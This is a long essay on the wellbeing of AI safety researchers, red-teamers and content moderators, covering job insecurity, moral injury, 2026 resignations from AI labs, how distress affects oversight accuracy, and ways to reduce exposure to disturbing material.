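The field has wealthy funders, and some of its fellowships pay well, but many people in it move from one short post to another. One estimate put the full-time staff of organisations that describe themselves as working on AI safety at about 1,100 in 2025, which is probably too low. Training programme organisers expected to offer 2,000 to 2,500 research fellowship places in 2026. These numbers can't be compared directly, because one counts jobs at a single time and the other counts places over a year. But many of the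 fellowships last only a few months, and their graduates then have to compete for a job or another fellowship. In an analysis of 647 people who had completed one of nine fellowships, about a fifth had also done another fellowship at some point.

Competition is fierce even for temporary posts. MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, has recently accepted only about 4 to 7 per cent of applicants. It once tracked 18 fellows who had gone on to a funded extension. Five months after the extension ended, six were doing independent research, four were in PhD programmes, three worked at established organisations and three were unemployed. The sample is too small to describe the whole field, but these fellows' situation closely resembles that of postdocs. Having to prove every few months that they deserve to be there may also explain why so many people feel like imposters.

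The reports from the AI Security Institute fit this explanation less well. The institute has £66 million a year and long-term funding commitments, so its staff are unlikely to worry about getting the next grant, though they do work intensely before each release.

Some people feel better once they start working on AI risk. Several respondents to the Clearer Thinking survey said their anxiety fell when they began to do something about the problem, and a couple complained that the survey had no option for saying that the work had improved their mental health. Because their fear came before the job, the fairest comparison might be with people who have the same beliefs about AI but work in an unrelated field.

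The two explanations can also strengthen each other. A researcher with three months left on her grant has a practical reason to work every weekend, and her belief that AI could kill everyone gives her a moral one. If she doesn't get the next grant, she loses both her income and her chance to help prevent the disaster she fears.

Researchers could learn much more by giving the same questionnaires to safety researchers and to other machine learning researchers with similar pay, hours and contracts, and by asking both groups how likely they think a catastrophe is. If distress rises with that estimate among people with equally secure jobs, fear of a catastrophe is probably causing some of it. If distress depends mainly on how many months remain on a contract, funders could help more by offering three-year grants than by providing counselling about extinction.

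## Moral injury and conflict with the employer

A safety researcher who believes that her employer is making a catastrophe more likely has a moral conflict that a three-year grant would do little to resolve. Red-teamers can have such conflicts because they write vile things to protect people, and content moderators because they may have to follow rules that leave vile things online.

Most research on moral injury is about soldiers, with some on police officers, health workers and social workers. Nobody seems to have measured it with a questionnaire in red-teamers, moderators or AI safety staff, so nobody knows how common it is among them.

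### From a bad shift to a lasting injury

Brett Litz and his co-authors published their theory of moral injury in 2009. According to *Mechanisms of Moral Injury Following Military Sexual Trauma and Combat*, the idea helped explain why combat veterans whose worst trauma was something they had done, or had failed to prevent, functioned worse than those whose worst trauma was a threat to their own lives.

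The theory can be applied to the moderator whose supervisor refused to report a video of a man beating a child:

1. She does something, fails to prevent it or witnesses it. Here, nobody told the police about the child.
2. The event clashes with one of her deepest moral beliefs, such as that an adult who knows a child is in danger must act.
3. She looks for an explanation. If she blames the quota, her distress may pass. If she decides that she is a coward and always will be, she may feel guilt and shame for years.
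4. She withdraws from other people, so she never hears from a friend that she had no way of finding the child.

According to *Healthcare Workers and COVID-19-Related Moral Injury*, people suffer lasting damage when they blame themselves rather than the situation, and see their fault as permanent and extending beyond that event. Withdrawing from others then prolongs the injury, because people often learn to forgive themselves by hearing a different account of what happened from someone they respect. The result can closely resemble PTSD.

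Two details suggest that the theory could fit AI work. First, non-disclosure agreements can isolate people who would rather talk. Second, Pendse and colleagues note that some moderators felt their ability to do the job "meant there was something wrong with them". According to the theory, this kind of explanation is a risk.

Jonathan Shay, the psychiatrist who introduced the concept, instead defined moral injury as a betrayal of what is right by someone with legitimate authority when the stakes are high. *Types of decorations, their social meaning and influence on moral injury* treats his definition and Litz's as complementary, since soldiers often blame both themselves and their leaders. But *Moral injury research at a crossroads* (2026) describes how Litz's version moved attention from relationships to damage inside the individual. An employer could easily do the same by offering counselling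 to someone whose real complaint is that managers ignored her warning.

The guilt that many safety researchers report isn't always moral injury. A researcher can feel guilty about taking Sunday off without having violated a deep moral belief.

### People who kill as part of their job

Pendse and colleagues summarise several studies of US veterans that found more PTSD symptoms among those who had killed someone, even after adjusting for exposure to violence. *Moral injury research at a crossroads* reports similar results for alcohol abuse, anger and relationship problems. So taking part in harm seems to add to the effect of witnessing it, though Pendse and colleagues don't say by how much. But the veterans who had killed had probably also been in some of the worst fighting, which a general measure of combat exposure may not fully capture.

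The evidence on slaughterhouse workers is harder to interpret. *The Psychological Impact of Slaughterhouse Employment*, a systematic review, describes growing evidence of PTSD symptoms that need clinical attention. Some researchers call this perpetration-induced traumatic stress, which affects people who helped to create a traumatic situation or believe they did. But these workers often do long shifts in cold, damp and noisy buildings, and slaughterhouses in the United States average two amputations a week. Such conditions could give someone nightmares even if they never killed an animal. For *Slaughtering for a living*, Victor and Barnard (2016) interviewed 13 slaughterfloor workers and two managers at a South African abattoir about how people adjust to the job, or fail to. Interviews like these can't separate the effect of killing from the effect of the working conditions.

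The closest comparison for red-teamers may be people who cull livestock to stop a disease outbreak, because they too do something distressing to prevent greater harm. Park, Chun and Joo (2020), in *Traumatic Stress of Frontline Workers in Culling Livestock Animals in South Korea*, surveyed such workers online and placed three quarters of them in a high-risk group for mental health. Their working conditions were very hard, and people with symptoms may have been more willing to answer, but a good purpose clearly doesn't protect everyone.

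The analogy with AI work is weakest for red-teamers, because the victims in their scenarios are usually imaginary. It is also weak for safety employees, because the catastrophe they fear hasn't happened, thousands of people would share responsibility for it, and they can still try to prevent it. A moderator who must leave a real threat online is closer to the people in these studies, since someone may get hurt because she wasn't allowed to remove it.

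### The tester, the moderator and the safety employee

A red-teamer who writes racist prompts may feel ashamed even though she has broken no rule and has probably made a product safer. *The role of measurement in moral injury care* (2026) points out that people can follow their profession's ethical standards and still violate their own beliefs, as when health workers ration treatment after a disaster. Pendse and colleagues draw on the psychologist Tory Higgins's theory that distress comes from a gap between who people think they are and who they feel they ought to be. The red-teamer probably most needs proof that her work led to a repair, because if the company ignores her findings, she has written racist abuse for no purpose.

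If a post mocking the parents of a murdered child doesn't break any rule, a moderator may have to approve it. She didn't write the rules, and her supervisor probably didn't either. *Part of a cog, of a system; a system that's broken* (Pearson, Owens and colleagues, 2026) is based on interviews with ten social work professionals in England who had to reconcile their professional ethics with their organisations' standards. Unlike a moderator, who has no client and only a few seconds for each post, a social worker can at least argue on behalf of a client she has met.

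*Protecting the Protectors*, which covers UK police officers and staff who investigate child sexual abuse material, is probably the closest thing to a study of moral injury in moderators. It describes earlier studies, most of them small, that linked moral injury and trauma among such investigators to excessive workloads, stigma about mental health and a lack of specialised therapy. But investigators can help to rescue a child or convict an abuser, which may make their work easier to live with than moderation.

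A safety employee who thinks her company's product is dangerous has a conflict that continues outside working hours. She may be angry with the company for building the product and with herself for taking its money. She also has to live with more doubt than a red-teamer or a moderator does. They know what they wrote or approved, while she is relying on a forecast that may be wrong.

Researchers could measure moral injury in these groups. They have created several questionnaires since 2009, according to *Moral trauma, moral distress, moral injury, and moral injury disorder*. Some cover events that could cause moral injury and others cover the symptoms. *The role of measurement in moral injury care* describes a survey of 1,232 veterans, health workers and first responders in which 47.3 per cent reported exposure to such events. Exposure doesn't always lead to injury, and nearly every red-teamer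 would count as exposed because acting against her own values is part of the job. An employer would therefore learn much more from the questions about symptoms.

### What departing staff said in 2026

Researchers were leaving AI companies with public warnings well before 2026. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks, and Jan Leike left OpenAI in 2024, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". According to Fortune (2026), Leike's post drew 6.1 million views. Jacob Coxon's post in September 2026 passed 100 million views within days.

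Coxon worked on pretraining, the first stage of training a model, rather than on safety. He was at OpenAI and then spent four months at Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reports that Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped the stakes, while Anthropic's staff understood them but raced anyway because they believed no rival would be as responsible.

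He also told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead. He feared that it would, because he thought a company under pressure to race has to cut corners.

*Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that neither company immediately answered the Associated Press, though Anthropic had recently said it was acting to put safety before speed when the two conflict. Two senior Anthropic employees replied publicly and largely agreed with Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's work on alignment, which aims to make AI systems act in line with human goals and values, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. He said Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team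 and was writing in a personal capacity, said that more senior employees were more worried.

David Robinson helped draft OpenAI's preparedness framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches. In an essay in *The Atlantic* in October 2026, he argued that OpenAI relied on releasing systems and fixing problems as they appeared, and that this was no longer acceptable for such powerful technology. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026) quotes his view that the company was sprinting between launches and "failing to achieve the level of care" it needed. He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power stations and airports, with several layers of protection against human error.

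OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. It also promised better security in its test environments, more work with outside evaluators and earlier detection of worrying behaviour. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) gives the reply some support. It reports that the company had cancelled its latest model because of safety problems found in testing, and had stopped training its most advanced models. Robinson could still be right, because a company that stops when it finds a danger may give its staff too little time to look for one.

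These statements, like Steven Adler's warning in 2025, are evidence of what people believed but not of their mental health. Not every resignation is an accusation against the employer, either. Mrinank Sharma warned that the world was in peril when he left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, but Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the ‘world is in peril’* reports that he was proud of his work there and worried about several connected crises, not only AI.

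### Whether to stay

In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, an appeal to staff at those companies. Coxon had made a similar plea a month earlier, when he asked lab researchers whether they should keep working quietly because "it's happening anyway" or call for different conditions.

One argument for leaving is that skilled people help a company race even when they disapprove of racing. Another is that they can speak more freely afterwards, as Hinton wanted to. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes a more practical argument from Robinson. He wonders whether he should have stayed and fought for change, but says he and his colleagues were so busy that they rarely had the chance even to consider it. He concludes that much of the pressure for safety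 has to come from outside.

The case for staying is that the company will probably build the model anyway, with someone less careful in the departing employee's place. Employees also learn about dangerous behaviour before the public does. They can sometimes criticise the company without resigning, and Hubinger's warning was striking because he still worked there. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, suggests that Hubinger and the researcher who quit reached opposite conclusions about the same argument, that if one company stops alone, the least cautious developer will take the lead.

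A company can use that reasoning to justify racing, and an employee can use it to justify staying whatever the company does, so it gives neither of them a point at which to stop. But if only the most worried people leave, less worried people will be left to read the test results, and few of those who leave can expect Coxon's audience. Sharma's resignation reached about 1 million views in its first 48 hours.

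An evaluator whose results can delay a launch has a better reason to stay in the job than someone whose work mainly makes models more capable. She can check whether she has real influence by listing the decisions her objections changed in the past year. She could also write down in advance what would make her resign, since small compromises are easy to accept one at a time.

Employees can also protest together without leaving. In July 2026, more than 1,300 people at leading AI companies signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development.

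Employees may come to feel complicit if they stay, or feel they gave up a chance to prevent a disaster if they leave. Litz's theory of moral injury covers both cases, but nobody seems to have compared how people feel a year after each decision.

### What an employer can change

Nobody seems to have tested whether changing how AI companies make decisions reduces moral injury. But the theory, and the complaints of people who left, suggest starting with who can delay a release, how companies handle objections, and whether people can refuse a task.

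Safety staff need to know that someone can and will delay a release. At OpenAI, a board committee has the final say on safety decisions, according to 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a Chinese account of Robinson's essay. It also describes a training run that staff stopped by hand two and a half hours after a monitoring system raised the alarm. So whoever is on duty at night also needs permission to stop a run without waiting for a manager.

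Companies disagree with their critics about where safety staff should work within the organization. The Next Web reports that OpenAI wanted its safety team inside its research division so that the team would have a say in decisions from the beginning. Critics answered that such a team is less independent and has less power to block a product. A company could get some of the benefits of both arrangements by placing safety researchers in the research teams and giving the power to delay a release to someone whose bonus and promotion don't depend on launch dates. Before testing begins, it should also write down which results would delay the release.

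People who object to a decision should get a written answer, with reasons, by a fixed date, from someone who can change the decision. Even a refusal may help if it tells the objector a fact she didn't know or shows that someone took her seriously. Only thanking her could make things worse, because she then has proof that the people in charge knew about her objection and did nothing.

Staff must also know what they may say and to whom. Shortly before Robinson's essay appeared, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. In a statement quoted in 凤凰网's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), the company said they had handled sensitive information outside its established procedures. Joshua Achiam, who had left OpenAI in July, agreed that safety researchers shouldn't be free to reveal any technical secret, but said the company needed to explain what kind of information justified the dismissals.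 Colleagues who don't know what the three did may decide it is safer to keep quiet. A company can make them less afraid to speak by publishing examples of what staff may disclose to managers, the board and regulators, in addition to any protection whistleblower law gives.

Red-teamers should be able to refuse a category of material without giving a reason or losing pay. Someone else will still have to test it, so the manager needs at least two willing people for each category. Otherwise, a tester who refuses will feel guilty about the colleague who gets her share. A moderator can't reasonably refuse to apply a rule whenever she dislikes it, but she can have a button that marks a post as "allowed but harmful" and sends it to the people who write the rules. They should then tell her what they decided. A safety employee who thinks a launch report is misleading should be able to refuse to sign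 it and have her objection attached to the board's copy.

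## How distress affects the quality of oversight

Nobody seems to have tested whether red-teamers, evaluators or safety researchers do less accurate work when they are distressed. Ren and colleagues asked red-teamers about stress but did not measure how many problems the red-teamers found or missed. In the Clearer Thinking survey, 52 per cent of respondents said psychological problems had at least moderately hurt their effectiveness, but anxious or guilty people may underrate their own work.

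Records of people's accuracy are scarce even for ordinary labelling. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) designed an AI system that takes over from people when their accuracy drops. They had no record of how one person's accuracy at labelling hate speech changes over a controlled sequence, so they made up three plausible patterns. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) assumes that accuracy rises by 6 per cent with each point of an annotator's mood on a ten-point scale, a figure adapted from research on productivity rather than measured in annotators.

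Distress could weaken oversight in at least four ways. A distressed reviewer may miss more harmful outputs, rate others as less severe because she has grown used to such material, avoid the worst topics, or resign and take her experience with her. The evidence for all four comes mostly from other jobs.

### Watching for something rare

Most people don't get noticeably less accurate during a short, easy task. Mou and colleagues examined the records of 2,571 crowdworkers who had each labelled 200 small pictures of subjects such as cats and trucks. Accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points from the first half of the session to the second for only 18 of them, and chance could explain a few of these drops.

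Signs of fatigue are clearer in harder work. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists who read mammograms at a workshop. They wrongly flagged 17.26 per cent of the healthy cases early in the morning and 28.30 per cent late in the morning, so tired people can err by flagging more rather than by letting more through. In another study, of 117,402 reports by trainee radiologists, the drafts differed more from the corrected versions as the day went on, with some recovery after lunch. These changes were modest, and Mou and colleagues had to exaggerate them before they affected their simulated system.

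Much oversight involves looking for something rare, such as one dangerous step in a long log of a model's actions. Psychologists have studied this kind of task since 1948, when Norman Mackworth reported that people who watched for brief signals missed more of them as time went on. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reports that the decline was clear after the first half hour. Urging people to pay attention made no difference, but a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on their performance reduced or removed the decline. In a later experiment, interruptions of 30 seconds every five minutes also helped greatly.

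The volunteers in these experiments watched clock hands and flashing lights, so they were probably bored rather than upset. The results apply best to evaluators who read long logs and moderators who review mostly harmless content, and less well to red-teamers, who have to keep coming up with new prompts.

### Errors that doctors report and errors that others record

Most research on whether distress itself leads to mistakes comes from hospitals. *Associations of physician burnout with career engagement and quality of patient care* (Hodkinson, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) combined 170 studies of 239,246 physicians. In the 35 studies that covered overall burnout and patient safety incidents, the odds of an incident were 2.04 times as high for physicians with burnout.

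The figure of 2.04 compares odds, though it is often described as double the risk. If 10 per cent of physicians without burnout had an incident, it would mean that about 18 per cent of those with burnout did. The results varied so much that a new study could plausibly find an odds ratio anywhere from 0.71, which would mean fewer incidents among physicians with burnout, to 5.81.

A more serious problem is that physicians reported their own errors in 31 of the 39 studies of safety incidents. Someone who is exhausted and feels like a failure may remember more of her mistakes, or count things as mistakes that a colleague wouldn't. The mistakes may also have caused the distress, since clinicians can become distressed after harming a patient. Most of the studies questioned people only once, so they can't establish which came first.

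The link between burnout and errors is much weaker when someone other than the physician records the errors. *Effect of burnout among physicians on observed adverse patient outcomes* (Mangory, Ali and colleagues, 2021) found 11 such studies. Four showed a clear link with burnout, six did not, and one had mixed results. In one of the six, a small American study, trainees with high burnout made fewer errors.

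In *Burnout and patient safety*, Montgomery, Chalili and colleagues (2026) checked the studies behind eight earlier reviews. The reviews list 231 studies, some of which appear in more than one review, and only 26 used recorded outcomes. One study compared self-reported errors with objective measures in the same trainee doctors. Those with burnout reported more errors than their colleagues, but the objective measures showed no difference. *Healthcare workers’ sustainable employability in relation to quality of care* describes two reviews with the same pattern.

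Research on nurses has found similar results. In a meta-analysis of 85 studies, burnt-out nurses rated the safety climate of their workplace 0.68 standard deviations lower than other nurses did. They also had more medication errors (a difference of 0.30 standard deviations) and patient falls (0.12), but burnout had no significant link with death rates. The link seems weaker for outcomes that depend less on a nurse's opinion.

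Depression may affect the quality of oversight more than burnout does. In a study of American trainee paediatricians that Mangory and colleagues describe, trained observers checked medication orders and found that depressed trainees made 6.2 times as many errors as the others, while those with burnout made about as many as those without it. Only about half of the 246 trainees took part, so few of the participants can have been depressed, and the true ratio could be quite different. But a two-year study of 31 French intensive care units also linked errors to symptoms of depression and not to burnout. These findings are a good reason to treat a high depression score on the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 more urgently than a high score on a burnout inventory.

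There is even less research on moral distress. *Integrating teamwork, clinician occupational well-being and patient safety* describes a study in which moral distress correlated with two kinds of medication error, at 0.20 and 0.24, and had no significant correlation with two others. It could account for at most about 6 per cent of the variation in any of the four.

Recorded errors aren't a perfect measure either, because somebody has to notice and report them. Montgomery and colleagues describe a Welsh scheme that trained hospital staff to report bad reactions to drugs. Reports rose by about 81 per cent, presumably because staff reported a larger share of reactions, not because the drugs had become more dangerous. Similarly, a red team that files fewer reports than before may be testing a safer model, or may have given up on reporting.

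Burnout may also impair the work of whole teams. In intensive care units in 48 Swiss hospitals, death rates were higher where staff were more emotionally exhausted. Even if one exhausted nurse makes no more errors than usual, an exhausted team may hand over patients badly and stop checking each other's work. But understaffing could explain both the exhaustion and the higher death rates.

### Catching 28 harmful outputs instead of 34

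A reviewer who catches fewer harmful outputs may have become worse at recognising harm, or she may recognise it as well as ever but need to be surer before she reports it. Signal detection theory separates these two failures. *Beyond detection rate* criticises vigilance research for relying on the share of targets people detect, because that share can't distinguish between them.

Suppose a reviewer reads 2,000 model outputs, of which 40 are seriously harmful. Her suspicion averages 0 for harmless outputs and 2 for harmful ones, with a standard deviation of 1 for each group, so some harmless outputs look worse to her than some harmful ones. The distance between the two averages is her sensitivity, which psychologists write as *d*′. She reports every output that raises her suspicion above a threshold of 1.0.

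The share of harmful outputs she catches is Φ(*d*′ − threshold), where Φ is the proportion of a normal distribution below a given point. Here that is Φ(1), or 84 per cent, so she catches about 34 of the 40. Her false alarm rate is Φ(−threshold), or 16 per cent, which gives 311 false alarms among the 1,960 harmless outputs.

| Reviewer | Sensitivity | Threshold | Harmful outputs caught | False alarms | Total reports |
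|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At her best | 2.0 | 1.0 | 34 | 311 | 345 |
| Needs to be surer | 2.0 | 1.5 | 28 | 131 | 159 |
| Worse at recognising harm | 1.5 | 1.0 | 28 | 311 | 339 |
| Skips 18 per cent of outputs | 2.0 | 1.0 | 28 | 255 | 283 |

The last three reviewers each miss six more harmful outputs than the first, but their work would look very different to a manager. The reviewer who needs to be surer before reporting an output would seem to have improved, because 18 per cent of her reports are now correct, up from 10 per cent. The reviewer who has become worse at recognising harm files almost as many reports as before, so a manager who only counts reports would not notice the decline.

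Researchers have disagreed since the early 1960s about what explains the vigilance decrement. Some experiments found that sensitivity fell, and others found that only the threshold rose. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* describes recent work that supports the threshold explanation. The threshold may rise because people lose motivation or want to avoid mistakes. In an experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, volunteers looked for a slightly larger disk in a row of six. Their sensitivity did not change over time, but their threshold rose, and it rose more when the larger disk appeared less often. At its rarest, the larger disk appeared 2 per cent of the time, the same share as the harmful outputs in this example.

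Klein and Feltmate add a third explanation, which is that people stop looking for a while. This reduces both correct reports and false alarms, as in the bottom row of the table. An analyst would calculate a sensitivity of about 1.6 and a threshold of about 1.1 from that reviewer's results, and might wrongly conclude that both had changed slightly.

### How seeded test items tell the failures apart

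In real work, nobody knows beforehand which outputs are harmful, so a manager can test a reviewer by adding seeded items, which are unmarked outputs that experts have already judged. Suppose the reviewer sees 100 harmful seeds and 100 harmless ones over several months. At her best, she reports about 84 of the harmful seeds and 16 of the harmless ones. If she later reports only 69 harmful seeds and 7 harmless ones, her threshold for reporting has risen. If she reports 69 harmful seeds but still reports 16 harmless ones, she has become worse at recognising harm.

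A raised threshold and reduced sensitivity have different remedies. A reviewer whose threshold has risen may need to go over borderline cases with colleagues, or hear that her reports lead to action. One whose sensitivity has fallen may need rest, retraining or a medical appointment.

A few seeds are almost useless for this. With ten harmless seeds, a manager would expect about one false alarm from one reviewer and two from the other. Even with 100, the results of 7 and 16 barely differ by more than chance would explain. Having a second person check everything the reviewer reports is easier, because the difference between 131 and 311 false alarms is clear. The manager then needs seeds only for the harmful outputs.

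But planting harmful outputs to test a reviewer adds to the exposure that may have caused the problem. If a manager planted 100 in one batch of 2,000 outputs, the reviewer would see 140 harmful outputs instead of 40. The test would also change the behaviour it measures, because people flag more outputs, harmful or not, when harmful ones are common. Planting five in each of 20 batches would avoid most of that change.

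Seeds also need to be as difficult as the real work. Of the 18 crowdworkers whose accuracy fell sharply in Mou and colleagues' data, nine had passed the attention checks. One of them got nine of the ten checks right but labelled only about 15 per cent of the pictures correctly for a stretch in the middle of the session.

### Growing used to harm

Some moderators say they shut down their feelings to get through a shift. If desensitisation also makes the material seem less serious, it should raise their threshold for reporting it. Nobody seems to have checked this by asking moderators to rate the same items before and after a year in the job.

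The nearest experiment tested whether content moderators are more likely to believe headlines they have seen before. In *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect*, Lin, Savio and colleagues (2024) worked with TaskUs, an outsourcing company, to test 199 of its moderators, mostly in India and the Philippines. The moderators rated how interesting 16 headlines about COVID-19 were, did another task, and then judged the accuracy of those headlines and 32 new ones. They rated 48.5 per cent of the repeated headlines as true, compared with 45.3 per cent of the new ones.

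Repetition made the moderators slightly more likely to believe true and false headlines alike, by about the same amount, and they could still tell the two apart as well as before. For someone whose job is to remove false claims, this means a higher threshold for removing them. The effect appeared after seeing each headline only once before, and there is no sign that the headlines upset anyone, so exposure can affect judgement without causing distress.

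In a second experiment, with 239 moderators, some rated the headlines' accuracy from the start instead of how interesting they were. This removed the effect for false headlines. Moderators who check facts all day may therefore already have some protection, although former moderators told *The Verge* that the material had gradually made them doubt parts of the history of the Holocaust.

Judgements also depend on what a person has just seen. One annotator for *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) noticed that after several highly subjective texts in a row, the next one seemed less subjective than it otherwise would have. A red-teamer who has just read ten descriptions of torture might likewise rate an ordinary threat as mild. This shift could disappear by the next morning, unlike desensitisation that builds up over months.

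When reviewers start flagging less material, a manager should check whether the form has changed before blaming distress. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) describes an experiment in which annotators labelled 46.6 per cent of tweets as hate speech when that question came first, but 39.3 per cent when a question about offensive language came before it. A redesigned form could therefore cause a similar fall in a team's monthly figures. A higher threshold for flagging can also be an improvement, if new reviewers tend to report too much and learn from experience what is dangerous.

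### Topics that people avoid

Avoidance is a symptom of trauma, and in oversight it can leave a gap that accuracy scores don't show. Suppose a red-teamer who has had nightmares about sexual violence spends an hour on that category instead of a day. Everything she reports may be correct, and items planted to check her work won't reveal the gap because she never opens most of the material. The final report lists few problems with sexual violence, and readers may conclude that the model is safe.

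People avoid distressing work when they can. The annotators in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* could opt out of rating toxic text or split their time between it and other tasks, and some opted out. This was a sensible protection and probably did the research little harm, because other people could rate the same text. But a red team of four may have nobody else to take over the work when someone opts out.

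The solution is to record how many prompts and hours each category received and report both figures beside the results. Managers should expect some people to look at more of the material than the job requires instead, as some moderators did.

Some gaps in testing would occur even if the testers weren't distressed. One red-teamer interviewed by Ren and colleagues worked in a team of four that monitored an automatic comment writer on a social media platform. Each member had a list of keywords, and their discussions never went beyond the lists. Another interviewee said that managers had ordered his team to stop its attacks because they wanted the defenders to win.

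### What a team loses when people leave

The evidence that burnout makes people want to leave is stronger than the evidence that it makes them careless. Hodkinson and colleagues found that the odds of intending to leave were 3.10 times as high among physicians with burnout as among those without. If 10 per cent of those without burnout intended to leave, about 26 per cent of those with burnout would. Self-report is less of a problem here because doctors know their own intentions best, but many people who intend to leave never do.

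ONS Voice's *Workplace Issues and Lack of Joy Drive Nurse Burnout* describes a survey of 15,738 nurses and 5,312 physicians at 60 American hospitals. More nurses and physicians left the hospitals where more nurses had burnout. Bad management could cause both the burnout and the departures, but physicians may also leave because they are tired of working with exhausted colleagues.

Experience matters to oversight because practice can make people better at telling signals from noise. At a conference in 1961, a researcher reported that people who repeated a vigilance task on a second day detected more signals and gave fewer false alarms. A change in their threshold for reporting a signal can't explain both improvements, because it would move detections and false alarms in the same direction.

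Suppose a reviewer with a sensitivity of 2 resigns, and her replacement starts at 1.5 and improves steadily to 2 over three months. If the replacement reads 2,000 outputs a week, she will miss roughly 37 harmful outputs that her predecessor would have caught. This figure doesn't account for the weeks when the post is empty or the time colleagues spend on training. Turnover among moderators is often high, so a company may go through this repeatedly.

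The loss may be greater when an evaluator leaves. Someone who has tested the last four models knows which strange results usually come from a broken test and which should be raised with the developer. Little of this is in the written instructions. If an evaluator leaves a week before a launch, there may be nobody left who is confident enough to argue for a delay.

### The claim that poor mental health costs 6–7 per cent of output

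One online post about anxiety in AI safety estimates that the field loses 6 to 7 per cent of its total output to poor mental health, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between about 3 and 13 per cent. The estimate comes from Fable 5, one of Anthropic's Claude models, which the writer asked for a rough calculation. The writer only skimmed the model's report but thought the real loss was probably larger.

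The post gives its result without the inputs, so readers can't check it. Any calculation of this kind depends heavily on how much work a distressed person loses. If half the workforce were distressed, the total loss would be 2.5 per cent if each of them lost a twentieth of their output, 6.25 per cent if they lost an eighth, and 12.5 per cent if they lost a quarter. These guesses cover almost all of the model's range, and nobody has measured which is closest.

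The post relies on the Clearer Thinking survey for evidence of how common the problems are, and assumes that the AI safety workers in the survey resembled the other respondents. The survey does not measure what the same people would have produced if they had been calm.

Output is also the wrong measure for oversight. The field loses something when a researcher writes 7 per cent fewer papers, but it could lose far more when an evaluator working at full speed misses one dangerous ability. The post suggests that the field should be willing to pay millions of dollars to recover one percentage point of output. Better support may well be worth that much, but an estimate based on output can't show that it is.

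### When fear helps

One reply to the post argues that believing AI could cause a catastrophe makes people anxious but also leads them to change careers and work hard. If so, counting only the hours lost to anxiety leaves out the extra hours people work because of the same belief. A researcher who stopped caring whether AI was dangerous would probably be less anxious but might also stop doing safety research.

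Lin and colleagues offer some evidence that concern can improve judgement. Moderators who were more worried about COVID-19 were better at telling true headlines about it from false ones. But the researchers had not planned this analysis, and the worried moderators may have done better because they had read more about the disease. Mangory and colleagues point out that doctors can stay engaged in their work despite some exhaustion, especially when they see its demands as a challenge rather than an obstacle.

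Fear may affect oversight partly by lowering the threshold for reporting. In a Danish study of family doctors, those with high anxiety ordered more prostate cancer tests for healthy men, while those with burnout did not. If fear lowered the reviewer's threshold in the earlier example from 1.0 to 0.5, she would catch 37 of the 40 harmful outputs instead of 34. She would also raise about 605 false alarms instead of 311, and her colleagues might stop reading her reports.

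Whether three more catches justify nearly 300 more false alarms depends on how much harm a miss would do. They probably don't for rude chatbot replies, but they almost certainly do for instructions on making a biological weapon. A team can set a low threshold for flagging such instructions in its test plan, and reviewers can apply it without being frightened.

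## How to reduce exposure without weakening the tests

A test plan can also settle who sees disturbing material, in what form and for how long. Workplace safety specialists deal with hazards in a fixed order, which they call the hierarchy of controls. A factory with toxic fumes first looks for a harmless solvent, then encloses the machine, then shortens the shifts beside it, and relies on masks only for the risk that remains. For disturbing material, the equivalent order is:

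1. remove the exposure, for example by letting software handle items that nobody needs to see;
2. reduce its intensity, for example with greyscale or muted sound;
3. limit its duration with shorter sessions, rotation and breaks;
4. rely on the person's resilience, with help from training and counselling.

Measures at the top of the hierarchy of controls come first because they protect everyone at once and keep working when people are tired. A mask protects only someone who wears it properly every time, and counselling often starts after the harm has begun. Pendse and colleagues aptly compare mental health care for red-teamers to firefighters' protective clothing, which safety specialists treat as a last resort.

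A red team may need a person to look at the material that harms her, so it can't always remove the hazard the way a factory can often replace a toxic solvent. The measure that protects people best can therefore weaken the test most, and a manager should try each change on seeded items before relying on it. These measures do little for safety researchers whose main hazard is fear of a catastrophe.

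### What filters leave for people

A company can introduce a filter safely by running it beside its moderators for a few weeks without letting it decide anything. The filter can then take over the kinds of post on which it and the moderators almost always agree. Someone still has to check a random sample of its decisions to find out what it gets wrong. If a reviewer checks 300 decisions and finds no mistakes, the error rate is probably below 1 per cent, which could still mean thousands of mistakes in a million posts.

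A filter protects a moderator only if her quota also falls, because filters work best on obvious cases and people still have to review the ambiguous ones. Suppose she reviews 1,000 posts a day, of which 100 are disturbing. A filter handles 800 of them, nearly all harmless, and leaves her with 200, of which 80 are disturbing. If the company then refills her queue to 1,000 with similar posts, she will see 400 disturbing posts a day, four times as many as before.

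Filters also move some of the exposure to other people. *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier* (Das, Dang and Lease, 2020) points out that someone has to label harmful examples before a filter can learn to recognise them. Even a fairly mild task can be upsetting in bulk, and the paper cites a report of nightmares among people who labelled news articles.

In automated red-teaming, one model can write the attacks and another can score the replies. The human tester starts with the scores and a short, neutral description of each reply. She reads in full only the replies with uncertain scores and a random sample of the rest. This could spare her from reading hundreds of cruel replies, but she may miss a kind of harm that neither model detects. Zhang and colleagues mention concerns about how many harms such tools find and whether they reduce exposure.

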